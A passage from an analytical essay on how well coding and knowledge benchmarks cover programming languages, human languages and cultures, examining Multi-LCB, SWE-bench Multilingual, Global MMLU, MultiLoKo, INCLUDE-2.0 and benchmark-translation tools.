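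Part of the preference for Python may also come from the wording of the problems rather than from a general habit of the models. On AixBench, the only one of the six benchmarks with no link to Python, the share of problems with a Python solution ranged from 39% to 78%, and two models used Java more often. This fits the idea that problems originally written for Python prompt models to answer in it.

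A model that prefers Python is not necessarily weak in other languages. It might choose Python whenever the prompt leaves the language open and still write excellent Go on request, and a team that works in Go would always request it. Twist and colleagues measured which languages models chose, not how well the models performed in each. The models they tested date from 2022 to 2024, so newer models may not share the preference.

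More recent data give the loop little support. In Amplifying's figures, agents made 20.2% of pull requests in Python projects, close to the 19.4% average for all languages and below the 23.6% for TypeScript. This is only weak evidence against a loop, since an agent working on an existing project normally has to use its language. The share for Go was lower, at 13.7%, but the figures can't show whether this is because agents do badly in Go, because employers forbid them, or for some other reason.

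GitHub's *Octoverse*, the company's annual review of activity on its site, describes "convenience loops", in which developers choose technologies that work well with AI. GitHub sells an AI coding tool, so it has an interest in this story. However, TypeScript overtook the other languages in 2025, despite the large number of Python benchmarks. AI tools may well influence developers' choices, but the idea that benchmarks influence models is still a guess. Testing it would require training similar models with different mixes of languages in their training targets, then comparing their choices and pass rates.

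## Whether scores in Python predict performance in other languages

A benchmark collection made up mostly of Python tasks does little harm if models do about as well in other languages. The cleanest way to test this is to give models the same problems in several languages, so that differences in score can't come from the choice of problems. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) did this with LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark that is continually updated with new problems from programming contests.

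### The same problems in twelve languages

Contest sites let people answer in many languages, so their problems rarely depend on a particular one. Problems from AtCoder and Codeforces, two of LiveCodeBench's three sources, require a program that reads text and prints an answer. In one problem, the program reads a number *N* and prints how many integers up to *N* have exactly nine divisors. To test another language, the researchers only had to name it in the prompt.

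Problems from the third source, LeetCode, took more work because they require a function with a Python header. Ivanova and colleagues wrote software that turns each function's inputs into lines of text. If a function takes the list [3, 2, 2] and the number 2, the program instead reads "3 2 2" on one line and "2" on the next. The software converts the hidden tests in the same way, so one set of tests works for all twelve languages. The researchers read about 500 of the tasks and found none where a language-specific feature caused trouble.

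They ran 22 open models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, giving 24 sets of results. The main comparison uses problems from February to May 2025, and the published percentages are consistent with a set of 131 tasks. The table gives pass rates in percent for six of the models, with GPT-OSS at medium effort.

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | Scala | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
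| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.6 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 43.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 64.0 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 44.1 | 51.7 | 43.6 | 53.2 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 22.7 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 23.0 |

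GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B Thinking and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B all solve about 64% of the problems in Python. In Go, they solve 60%, 44% and 12% respectively, a difference that a team using Go could not have predicted from the Python scores.

Python scores predict performance in some languages much better than in others. The five results with the highest averages are all slightly higher in C++ than in Python, and their Java scores are within two points of their Python scores. Across all 24 results, using the Python score to estimate the equally weighted average of the twelve languages gives an overestimate of about 10 points on average. For individual models, the error ranges from an underestimate of 1 point to an overestimate of 42.

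Rankings also change between languages. Ivanova and colleagues point out that Qwen3-235B Thinking beats GPT-OSS-120B in Python but loses to it in Go, Rust and four other languages. The Python lead is only 2.9 points, or about four tasks, so it is fairer to call the two models nearly tied in that language. In Rust, GPT-OSS-120B leads by 23 points.

The reversal is clearer with Nemotron, which beats the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B by 21 points in Python but trails it by 23 in Go and 37 in Rust. Even Seed-Coder, with about a third of Nemotron's Python score, solves nearly twice as many of the problems in Go as Nemotron does.

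### How much of the gap is about programming

Some of these differences come from the test rather than from the models' ability in a language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solves 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript, so a model that can solve a problem in one should be able to solve it in the other. Most of the JavaScript failures must therefore have an incidental cause. The model may be misreading the input format, a possibility that Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge.

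They also argue that the conversion made the Python tasks no harder, because their Python scores differ from the published ones by only about 3 points on average. But 16 of the 17 scores they compare are lower than the published ones. Different settings might explain this. If the new format is responsible, it may lower scores more in Java, C# and Go. The researchers found many more crashes in those languages than in Python and linked them to the extra code needed to read input.

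Old software is another possible cause. According to the paper's main text, the C# programs ran on .NET 8 and the Java programs on version 21, but an appendix lists Mono, an older system for running C#, and Java 8. It also lists Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016. If the appendix is right, some correct programs that use newer language features would have failed to compile. GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest in C# (57.3%) and Scala (54.1%), and at least 66% in every other language. However, DeepSeek-R1 reached 62.3% in Scala on the same system, so the compiler can't be the whole explanation.

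When models get more attempts, some gaps between languages nearly close while others stay large. With ten tries per problem, GPT-OSS-120B solves 87% in Python and 84% in both C# and Scala, so it can solve nearly all the same problems in those languages, but less reliably. Nemotron, also with ten tries, solves 84% in Python, 40% in Go and 18% in Rust. A company that tests the generated code and lets the model try again would notice the first kind of gap much less than the second.

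In almost every language, the most common failure is a program that runs but gives a wrong answer. Programs in compiled languages such as Go and Rust also sometimes fail to compile, for example because of missing imports or mismatched types. This is consistent with the idea that knowledge of algorithms carries over from Python better than the ability to write code that compiles.

### Overfitting and contamination

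Ivanova and colleagues describe Nemotron's results as evidence of "Python overfitting". The term could mean that a model has memorised a Python benchmark, or that its training was too narrow. They favour the second explanation, saying that Nemotron and a closely related model had no explicit training in several languages. Both models also do moderately well in C++ and Java, which memorised Python answers wouldn't easily explain. But they didn't compare models that differed only in their training data, so the cause is still uncertain. If they are right, a developer could raise a model's score on an all-Python benchmark by training it narrowly, and the benchmark wouldn't measure the resulting weakness in other languages.

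The evidence for "language-specific contamination", which the abstract also reports, is weaker. Pass rates are lower on newer problems, with the best models solving about 80% of those from 2023 and about 60% of those from 2025. Models may have seen the older problems in training, or the contests may have become harder. An appendix mentions both possibilities. It also says that the decline is similar in every language and that this suggests the causes are not language-specific, which contradicts the abstract.

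The paper's tables allow a rough check for contamination. If models had seen solutions to the older problems mostly in Python, their lead in Python should be larger on those problems. For the seven Qwen3 reasoning models, Python leads Go by an average of 26.5 points on all 1,055 tasks and by 17.5 points on the newest ones. Contamination could cause this difference, but so could the older problems being easier, because a model that often makes mistakes in Go loses more points when it knows how to solve more of the problems. The models' average pass rate in Go is 65% of their Python rate on the full set and 70% on the newest tasks, so contamination can explain little of the difference.

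All of these models are open and date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models are much stronger. The results show that a Python score can be badly misleading, but not how often this happens for current models.

### Repairs to real projects

Newer results come from tests on real software. In 2025 Kabir Khandpur worked with the SWE-bench team to build SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks from just over 40 projects in nine languages: C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. The tasks use the same format and grading as SWE-bench. Khandpur chose popular languages and well-known projects, dropped about 30% of the projects because they were too slow or difficult to build and test, and checked each task by hand. The median fix changes 10 lines.

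In the first test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of these tasks, compared with 63% on SWE-bench Verified. Khandpur concluded that language models seem more proficient in Python than in other languages. That may be true, but the two benchmarks contain different tasks. Humans reviewed the tasks in Verified, nearly half of them come from Django, and they are more exposed to contamination because they have been public for longer. Any of these differences could produce a gap even if a model were equally good in every language.

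The results by language have the same problem.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 58% |
| Java | 43 | 53% |
| PHP | 43 | 49% |
| Ruby | 44 | 43% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 35% |
| Go | 42 | 31% |
| C and C++ | 42 | 29% |

A third of the Go tasks come from one project, the web server Caddy. The model solved only 2 of those 14 tasks, compared with 39% of the other Go tasks, so Caddy may partly explain the low Go score. Khandpur also warns that tasks in some languages may be harder. The number of lines in the human fix doesn't explain the pattern, since the model did best in Rust, where the fixes were longer than average.

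Rust's position also depends on the benchmark. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) is a similar collection of 2,132 tasks in eight languages, including Python. In its early results, the best agent solved only about 12% of the Rust tasks. Unlike SWE-bench Multilingual, it includes human ratings of each task's difficulty, so readers can compare languages on tasks of similar difficulty.

### How the gap has changed

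The gap between the two SWE-bench scores is much smaller in newer models. The next table compares the 2025 result with scores that Anthropic reported in 2026. The Verified scores for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 come from R&D World (2026), and the Verified score for Opus 4.6 comes from a blog post, *Claude Opus 4.6 Review 2026* (2026). The Multilingual score for Mythos 5 comes from jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises Anthropic's report on that model.

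| Model | Released | Verified (Python) | Multilingual | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 63% | 43% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | 87.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 95.5% | 92.2% | 3.3 |

The drop from 20 points to between 3 and 7 is too large to be chance, but the changes since then are harder to interpret. With 500 tasks in one set and 300 in the other, the gap for Opus 4.6 has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could easily be zero or 6 points.

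Scores close to 100% also leave little room for a gap in points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about 1.5 times as often on Multilingual as on Verified. That ratio was 1.2 for Opus 4.6, 2.1 for Mythos Preview and 1.7 for Mythos 5. By this measure, the gap hasn't steadily narrowed, though the newer models fail much less often on both benchmarks.

Contamination could bias the comparison in either direction. Some of Verified's tasks are faulty, so scores above 90% probably reflect some memorization or good guesses. If that inflates Verified scores more than Multilingual scores, the real difference between languages is smaller than the table shows. But the Multilingual tasks also come from public projects, and developers now report scores on them, so models may have become better at that particular test too.

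The newest results are higher still. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* page, which collects developers' scores, lists 89.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 96.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified when Vals AI tested it, over 7 points above its Multilingual score, but differences between Vals AI's and Anthropic's test set-ups may account for part of the gap.

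Fable 5.2's score should reassure the Go team, because the model failed only about 10 of the 300 tasks. Even if all 10 were in Go, it would have solved about 32 of the 42 Go tasks, or 76%. Mythos 5 failed about 23 tasks, so its minimum in Go is only 44%. A very high average over several languages therefore limits how poorly a model can have done in each of them, whereas even a perfect score on Python tasks sets no minimum for other languages. The minimum for Go applies only to these tasks, though, and 42 small repairs to five well-known projects represent little of the work that people do in Go.

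LLM Reference also lists two open IBM models, added in October 2026, with lower scores of 41.9% and 30.8%. A company that runs a small model on its own machines has more reason to test the model in the programming language it uses than a company with the best model available.

### The argument from general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as Epoch AI's correlations show. If a single general ability explains all these scores, a test in Python alone might measure it well enough to roughly predict performance in untested languages.

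Latent factor models turn this idea into something testable. A latent factor is a quality that nobody observes directly and that explains why several scores rise and fall together. In a common version, the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(\theta_m - d_b)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Researchers know only the scores, and they look for the values of θ, *d* and *a* that reproduce them best. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index works like this. More elaborate versions have several abilities per model, such as one for reasoning and one for knowledge.

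Evaluators can also rate each task on scales of how much it demands of several general abilities, then find the level of demand at which a model starts to fail. They can rate a task before any model has tried it, so this method can make predictions about new tasks. But if the scales cover only reasoning and general technical knowledge, and not knowledge of particular programming languages, a Go task and its Python equivalent would get the same rating, and the method would predict the same pass rate for both.

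General scales already inform decisions about risk. Anthropic (2026) used its own version of the Epoch index as part of its case that Mythos 5 was not speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree. The model's score exceeded the past trend by about as much as Mythos Preview's had, and Anthropic argued that a compounding speed-up would look different. Whether the index includes tasks in Go probably matters little for judging the overall pace of progress.

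### Why a correlation doesn't give the pass rate

Python scores can predict how models will rank in Go without indicating how hard Go is for them. If *a* is 1 for both languages and the Python test has a difficulty of 0, the formula gives two models with abilities of 2 and 1 Python scores of 88% and 73%. With those same Python scores, the models would score 73% and 50% in Go if the Go test had a difficulty of 1, but 27% and 12% if it had a difficulty of 3. In both cases the first model is ahead in both languages, and a larger group of such models would have a rank correlation of 1.

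Someone has to test at least a few models in Go to find out whether Python scores predict Go scores. If one ability explains the scores in both languages, a handful of Go results would be enough to predict the rest. A team that works in Go could then get a decent estimate of a new model's Go performance from its Python score.

In the *Multi-LCB* results, Python scores predict Go scores only fairly well. The rank correlation between the two is 0.64 across the 24 results, rising to 0.88 without the two Nemotron models. Despite this high correlation, the remaining 22 results are about 12 points lower in Go than in Python on average, and the gap varies from 0 to 31 points.

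A straight line fitted to the 22 results predicts a model's Go score from its Python score with a typical error of about 9 points. For OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, it predicts about 50%, but the actual score is 11.5%. The line fails because Nemotron's training apparently differed from that of the other models, which can't be detected from its Python score.

The correlation is also weaker among strong models, which are usually the only ones people consider when choosing a model. Part of the correlation comes from comparing models that differ a lot in overall strength. Six of the 24 results have Python scores between 63% and 74%, but their Go scores range from 11.5% to 69.9%. Kearns makes the related criticism that the abilities found by latent factor models often stand in for a model's size. Size explains why big models beat small ones in every language, but it doesn't help predict which of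 two big models writes better Go.

General ability is therefore a good reason to expect that a much better Python model will also be better at Go, but it doesn't allow a reliable estimate of how often the Go code will work. The new SWE-bench scores make a large gap less likely for the best current models in widely used languages, but this evidence comes from tests in those languages rather than from the correlation.

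### Languages and tasks with little testing

Both *Multi-LCB* and SWE-bench Multilingual chose their languages largely by popularity, so they are least informative about the languages models have probably been trained on least. Ivanova and colleagues name Swift, Haskell and R as important omissions. They mention another extension of LiveCodeBench that covers R, Lua, Julia, OCaml and Fortran, but it uses only some of LiveCodeBench's problems. SWE-bench Multilingual has no C#, Kotlin, Swift or Scala.

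Scala, one of the least used of the twelve languages in *Multi-LCB*, has the lowest average pass rate, at under 29% compared with 48% for Python. This is weak evidence that scores would be even lower in rarer languages, because it comes from one language tested with a possibly outdated compiler. Models might also do well in a rare language that closely resembles a common one. A language that a company invented for its own use is a harder case, since a model may have seen no examples of it.

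Even for popular languages, the tests leave out a lot. Contest problems work in every language because they avoid features specific to any one of them, so a high Go score in *Multi-LCB* is little evidence that a model can use Go's concurrency tools. The Go tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual come from real Go projects and are more likely to involve those tools, but there are only 42 of them and all are repairs. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can design a large new program in Go or move an old one from Python to Go.

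## Culture and human language in knowledge benchmarks

Questions about the world are harder to sort by culture than programs are to sort by language. A Go compiler will reject almost any program that isn't in Go, but a question in Spanish about the speed limit in towns could come from a Mexican driving test, a Bolivian one, or a translated American one. The right answer may differ between the three, and the question may be labeled only "Spanish".

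Such a question has a language, a place it is about, and a set of norms that make one answer correct, such as a country's laws, customs or school curriculum. These are separate facets. The speed limit question depends on norms even if it doesn't mention a place. Schools in two countries may teach different accounts of the same war, so the same question about one place can have more than one accepted answer. A question about Hindu deities can be written in English.

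Researchers often use language or region as a proxy for culture. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on the cultural abilities of language models, found that 72.8% of the papers used language as their main proxy and 22.2% used a country or region.

### Cultural knowledge in MMLU

Developers have often tested models in other languages by translating MMLU from English. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the test depends on particular cultures and places in *Global MMLU*. They drew 50 questions at random from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and recruited 200 professional and volunteer annotators. At least three annotators marked whether answering each question correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English, and a mark counted if at least half of them agreed on it.

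By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culture-dependent and the rest were culture-neutral. The paper's introduction overstates the result by describing the 28% as needing knowledge of Western cultures, when the figure includes every culture and region. Two-thirds of the 792 required knowledge of a region, with or without knowledge of a culture. Across subject areas, the culture-dependent share ranged from 442 of 650 questions in the humanities to 23 of 950 in science, technology and maths. Each subject supplied 50 questions regardless of its size, so the share in the full test of about 14,000 questions could differ somewhat.

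Only about 19% of the MMLU sample needed regional knowledge. Among questions that concerned a single region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe, a total of 84.9%. Questions that needed knowledge of either region therefore made up roughly 16% of the sample.

The culture labels were just as lopsided, with 86.5% Western, 4.0% South Asian, 2.7% Middle Eastern and 1.1% African. Almost three-quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. Iraq accounted for 37.5% of the Middle Eastern questions and Turkey for 25%, which is consistent with a total of eight questions.

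The Moral Scenarios subject shows why norms need their own facet, separate from language. Its questions must be answered by US moral standards, so annotators marked all 50 of them as culture-dependent. A Hindi translation of these questions still requires American moral judgements.

### Whether cultural questions change the rankings

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 42 languages. In each language, they ranked the models on all the annotated questions, then separately on the culture-neutral and culture-dependent ones. Compared with the ranking on all the annotated questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the culture-neutral questions, by a total of 3.7 places, while 5.7 changed rank on the culture-dependent questions, by a total of 7.3 places.

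Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural content has a significant effect on rankings, but the evidence is fairly weak. A total of 7.3 places is only about half a place per model. Culture-neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so the ranking on them was bound to resemble the overall one. Chance has a larger effect on the ranking for culture-dependent questions, because there are only 792 of them.

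The two groups also cover different subjects. Of the culture-dependent questions, 56% are from the humanities, while 45% of the culture-neutral ones are from science, technology and maths. A model that is relatively good at history could therefore rank higher on the culture-dependent questions without knowing more about any culture.

The mix of subjects affected the scores. Large open models averaged 66.8% on culture-dependent questions and 61.6% on culture-neutral ones. But models did worse on the culture-dependent questions in a smaller test by Singh and colleagues, which had 200 questions of each kind per language and a similar mix of subjects in both groups. Singh and colleagues also report that results on the culture-dependent questions were still less stable, so culture may explain some of the changes in rank.

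### The supply of multilingual tests

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contained test data in languages other than English. It excludes English-only datasets, but English was still the most common language, appearing nearly 1,000 times. Chinese, Spanish, French and German were also near the top. Like the counts of code benchmarks, these counts don't show the share of questions in each language.

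Institutions in China, India, Germany, the UK and the US produced at least 40% of the benchmarks. China's share rose from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024. Wu and colleagues recorded where the benchmarks' makers worked, although their abstract presents these countries as the source of the content. A team in Germany could have written questions about Kenya, so these figures don't measure which places the questions cover.

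Most of the benchmarks (61.4%) used text originally written in the language they tested. Another 13.2% used human translations, and about 19% used machine translation. But a benchmark that uses text in a local language doesn't necessarily test local knowledge. The most common task was classifying texts, and classifying a Hindi film review as favourable or unfavourable doesn't require much knowledge of India.

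### Agreement with human judgements

Wu and colleagues also compared benchmarks with votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. They ranked 30 models by these votes as of December 2024 and by scores on eight tests in up to five languages. For Chinese, they added CMMLU, a test made from real Chinese exam questions. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and votes for five of the tests in Chinese.

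| Test | Content | Origin | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School maths | Translated from English | 0.855 |
| ARC | Science questions | Machine translation from English | 0.818 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | Written in Chinese | 0.682 |
| Global-MMLU | MMLU's academic subjects | Human translation from English | 0.487 |
| MMLU | The same subjects | Machine translation from English | 0.473 |

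CMMLU agrees with the votes better than either translation of MMLU, and Wu and colleagues conclude that locally written benchmarks are crucial. This is limited support for such a broad conclusion, because it comes from one language and 30 models. With so few models, the 95% margin around a correlation of 0.473 runs from about 0.14 to 0.71. (The tests share the same models, so the difference between two correlations is probably more certain than this range suggests.)

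Two translated tests also agreed with the votes better than CMMLU did, so a test's subject may matter more than where its questions come from. Human translation raised MMLU's correlation only slightly, by between 0.004 and 0.028 across the five languages.

The votes themselves may be a poor measure of local knowledge. Writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of requests in each of six languages in a sample from Chatbot Arena and another collection of chats. People who want help with a letter may vote for the better-written response. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that 76.3% of 600 Arena conversations were in English, although English accounts for an estimated 25.9% of internet users. If Wu and colleagues used the site's overall ranking for every language, that ranking would mostly reflect the preferences of people writing in English.

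### Local and translated questions side by side

In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) compared the two kinds of question more directly. They started from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages and dropped topics known around the world, such as YouTube. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language about the remaining topics. Human translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages, so each of those languages has a local set and a translated set.

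Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models, mostly from 2024, and the best averaged 34.4% on the local questions. Switching from local to translated questions didn't change the order of the models, but a model's score in a single language could differ by as much as 22 points between the two sets. They conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models on average but not for judging how well a model does in a particular language.

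The stable ranking is evidence that translated tests don't lead people to choose the wrong model. However, rankings are more likely to stay stable when models' scores differ as much as these did, with the weakest model averaging only 2.5%.

Culture may not explain all of the 22-point difference. Models got their second-highest average score in Tagalog, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions were less complex. Locally written tests generally have this weakness because each language has different questions. A higher score in Tagalog than in Malay therefore isn't good evidence that a model knows more about the Philippines than about Malaysia.

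### INCLUDE-2.0

In 2024, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues released *INCLUDE*, a test in 44 languages that used questions from local exams. Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Contributors collected them from school and university exams, professional certificates and licence tests, such as driving exams. About 78% of the data had not appeared in public benchmarks, which should reduce contamination.

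GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into four kinds and translated them all into English. The table gives pass rates in percent for three of the models tested, first in the original language and then in English. The averages give each language equal weight.

| Kind of question | Example | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | A law of physics | 81.1 / 75.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 76.0 |
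| Answer depends on the country | The voting age | 77.7 / 69.7 | 76.2 / 71.6 | 75.9 / 67.7 |
| Widely documented fact about a region | A major historical event | 86.4 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 82.2 |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | A traditional instrument | 75.2 / 63.3 | 72.5 / 63.4 | 67.0 / 60.8 |
| All questions | | 79.7 / 71.2 | 77.5 / 71.3 | 74.5 / 70.2 |

In the original languages, the three models score 11 to 16 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented ones. All three have successors, which may do better. Part of the gap may also be circular, because GPT-5.5 classified the facts and may have labelled those it didn't recognise as local. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that this category is based on a judgement about availability, not an independent measure of it.

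The English scores help separate the effect of language from that of local knowledge. GPT-5.5 scores 2.7 points higher in the original language than in English on questions with the same answer everywhere, and 9.1 points higher on facts from local sources. The second gain is larger than the first by 6.4 points for GPT-5.5, 6.3 for Gemini and 5.2 for Claude. So the original language seems to help particularly with local facts.

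One possible explanation is that models recall a fact more easily in the language in which they learned it. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) supports this. The models it tested were more proficient in English but nearly always had better access to local knowledge in the local language. Another possible explanation is that the English translations, which nobody fully checked, lost or garbled some local names. Most open models on INCLUDE-2.0 did better in English even on regional questions, perhaps because they are weaker in the original languages.

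Each prompt in the test names the country that the question comes from, so a model doesn't have to infer which country's rules apply. This makes that part of the task easier than in ordinary use, where someone might ask in Spanish about the voting age without mentioning a country.

The overall ranking is again a fairly good guide to the rankings within single languages, which correlated strongly with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average. Another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

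The models' knowledge has larger gaps than the scores show. On 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. Romanou and colleagues interpret these questions as testing facts that current models lack. That is the most likely explanation, though wrong answer keys could produce the same result.

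INCLUDE-2.0 is itself unbalanced. It has 24,102 questions in Persian and 130 in Slovak, so when each language has equal weight, one Slovak question counts as much as 185 Persian ones. Nigeria strongly influences the average because it supplies 13 of the 91 languages, while the 20 countries with questions in Spanish share the weight of one language. No questions were originally in English, so the test can't show whether models know more about the United States or Britain than about other countries.

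### What a high score on translated MMLU shows

A model that scores 95% on MMLU in Swahili evidently understands the language well and can answer questions in it on many academic subjects. Most of MMLU is culture-neutral, so the score is good evidence that the model could help a student in Nairobi with chemistry.

The score provides very little evidence about a model's accuracy on Kenyan law or customs. Questions labelled as needing knowledge of African culture make up about 0.1% of the annotated sample, so a model that failed all of them would lose about a tenth of a percentage point. The questions on American history and law also lower the score of a model that is accurate about Kenya but less accurate about the United States. For a Kenyan user, this effect is an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

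The same caution applies to scores relative to English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives Claude's score in each language as a percentage of its English score. If the questions are the same in every language, the percentage usefully measures how much ability a model loses when the language changes. But if those questions were translated from English, a percentage close to 100% doesn't show that the model knows as much about Kenya as about the United States.

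A model can be fluent in a language and still lack local knowledge. *MSQA* (2026), a factual test with questions written separately for each language, compares two small models of the same size. The one trained with a focus on French answered 13.10% of the French questions correctly, and the general multilingual model answered 3.57%. One pair of small models can't show how common this gap is among the best models.

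Translation can also distort how a benchmark measures language ability. For Yoruba, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. They suggest the models learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test would overstate how well these models understand the Yoruba that people write.

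### Countries as a proxy for culture

Counting questions by country treats everyone in a country as having the same culture and hides ethnic, religious and linguistic differences among them. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises several benchmarks for this, including one that treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

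A benchmark can also include many questions about a country but cover little of it. Zahra and colleagues found that about 117 (2.70%) of the 4,326 short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA came from one person's preoccupation with founding dates in Colombia. A count by country would make Colombia look well covered. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) argues more broadly that a test may appear cross-cultural but cover only a narrow part of culture, such as trivia.

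Defenders of country labels can reply that a crude measure is enough to find a large gap. The survey *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) calls such proxies practically useful for showing that non-Western practices have limited representation. If a test has hardly any questions about Africa, it can't cover African cultures well, however one divides them. But having many questions about a place doesn't guarantee good coverage of its cultures, as the Colombian dates show. For laws and licences, the country is often the right unit because the rules differ between countries.

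### Disagreement between annotators

People also disagree about which questions depend on culture. In Singh and colleagues' study, they disagreed most about Moral Scenarios and not at all about anatomy. This has little effect on the overall result, because counting all 50 Moral Scenarios questions as culture-neutral would only lower the culture-dependent share from 28% to 26%.

Agreement can also be misleading, since a custom may seem universal to people who share it. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) lists concerns about supposedly universal values among the limitations that researchers report. If annotators overlooked their own assumptions, they marked too few questions, and the true share is above 28%.

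The finer categories in INCLUDE-2.0 are less certain. Two people who sorted 100 of its questions, working from English translations, agreed on 76. GPT-5.5 matched each person's labels 79.5% of the time on average, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives 76%, apparently by mistake. At either rate, individual labels are often debatable. Random errors would make the gap between widely documented and local facts look smaller, but systematic errors by GPT-5.5 could make it look larger.

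### Weighting by the number of users

A test for a product with many American users should arguably include many questions about the United States. People in other countries also ask about the United States, for work, study or travel. So target weights based on use would give countries different numbers of questions, and MMLU's emphasis on the United States is a fault only for some purposes.

The number of users in a country is a poor guide to what people there ask about, and usage logs don't include the questions they have given up asking. A clinic in Accra needs Ghana's prescription rules no matter how many of the model's other users live in the United States, and a model that gives American rules instead could endanger patients.

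## Ways to fill the gaps or report them

A benchmark builder who finds no Go tasks in a collection can translate existing tasks into Go or build new ones from Go projects. If the budget covers several languages, the builder also has to decide how many tasks each one gets. Anyone who publishes scores can report them in a way that makes the remaining gaps clear to readers. These approaches can be combined, but each is incomplete.

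| Response | What it fixes | Main cost | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate existing tests | Missing languages, with the same problems in each | A small translator for each language | Features that the original language lacks |
| Build tests from native projects | Missing languages and their own features | Getting projects to run and checking their tests | Fair comparison between languages |
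| Set item numbers deliberately | Poor balance | Agreeing on target weights | Precision in languages with little weight |
| Report scores by language | Misreading of the headline score | Labelling the items | The gaps themselves |

### Translating existing tests

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 more programming languages. Its tool converts only each function's header, the description of what it should do, the unit tests and, where the new language needs them, the data types. It can skip the function's body because the model being tested has to write that part.

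One HumanEval problem, for example, is to write a function that takes a dictionary and returns True if its keys are all lower case or all upper case. In the Perl version, the dictionary becomes a "hash", Perl's name for a similar structure, and True becomes 1. The tool rewrites each test to compare the function's output with the right Perl value. Translating into some languages takes more care. If a Python function can return either a number or nothing, the Rust test has to check for `Some(5)` instead of 5. Even so, each translator is only about 200 lines of code.

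*Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presents BabelCode, a similar tool for 14 languages. It describes a test's inputs and outputs in a language-neutral notation. For instance, `map<string; list<integer>>` means a table linking text to lists of whole numbers. BabelCode then writes the test values in the target language, inserts them into a test script template and runs the script. The original problems therefore don't have to be in Python.

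When a benchmark is translated, small differences between languages can make a correct answer fail. For example, Python rounds 2.5 to 2, while JavaScript rounds it to 3. *CodeGeeX* (2023) translated HumanEval by hand into four languages and changed the expected answers where rounding differed. Automatic translation can miss such details. Orlanski and colleagues report significant errors in several of MultiPL-E's languages and criticise its Scala problems for using a list type borrowed from Java.

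Translation is useful mainly because it gives every language the same problems, as in *Multi-LCB*. Its main weakness is that the problems test little that is particular to the new language. MultiPL-E's tests give a function plain data, such as numbers and lists, and check the plain data it returns. A Go function that adds up a list doesn't need to run two computations at once, so a model could solve every translated Go problem without being able to write concurrent Go code.

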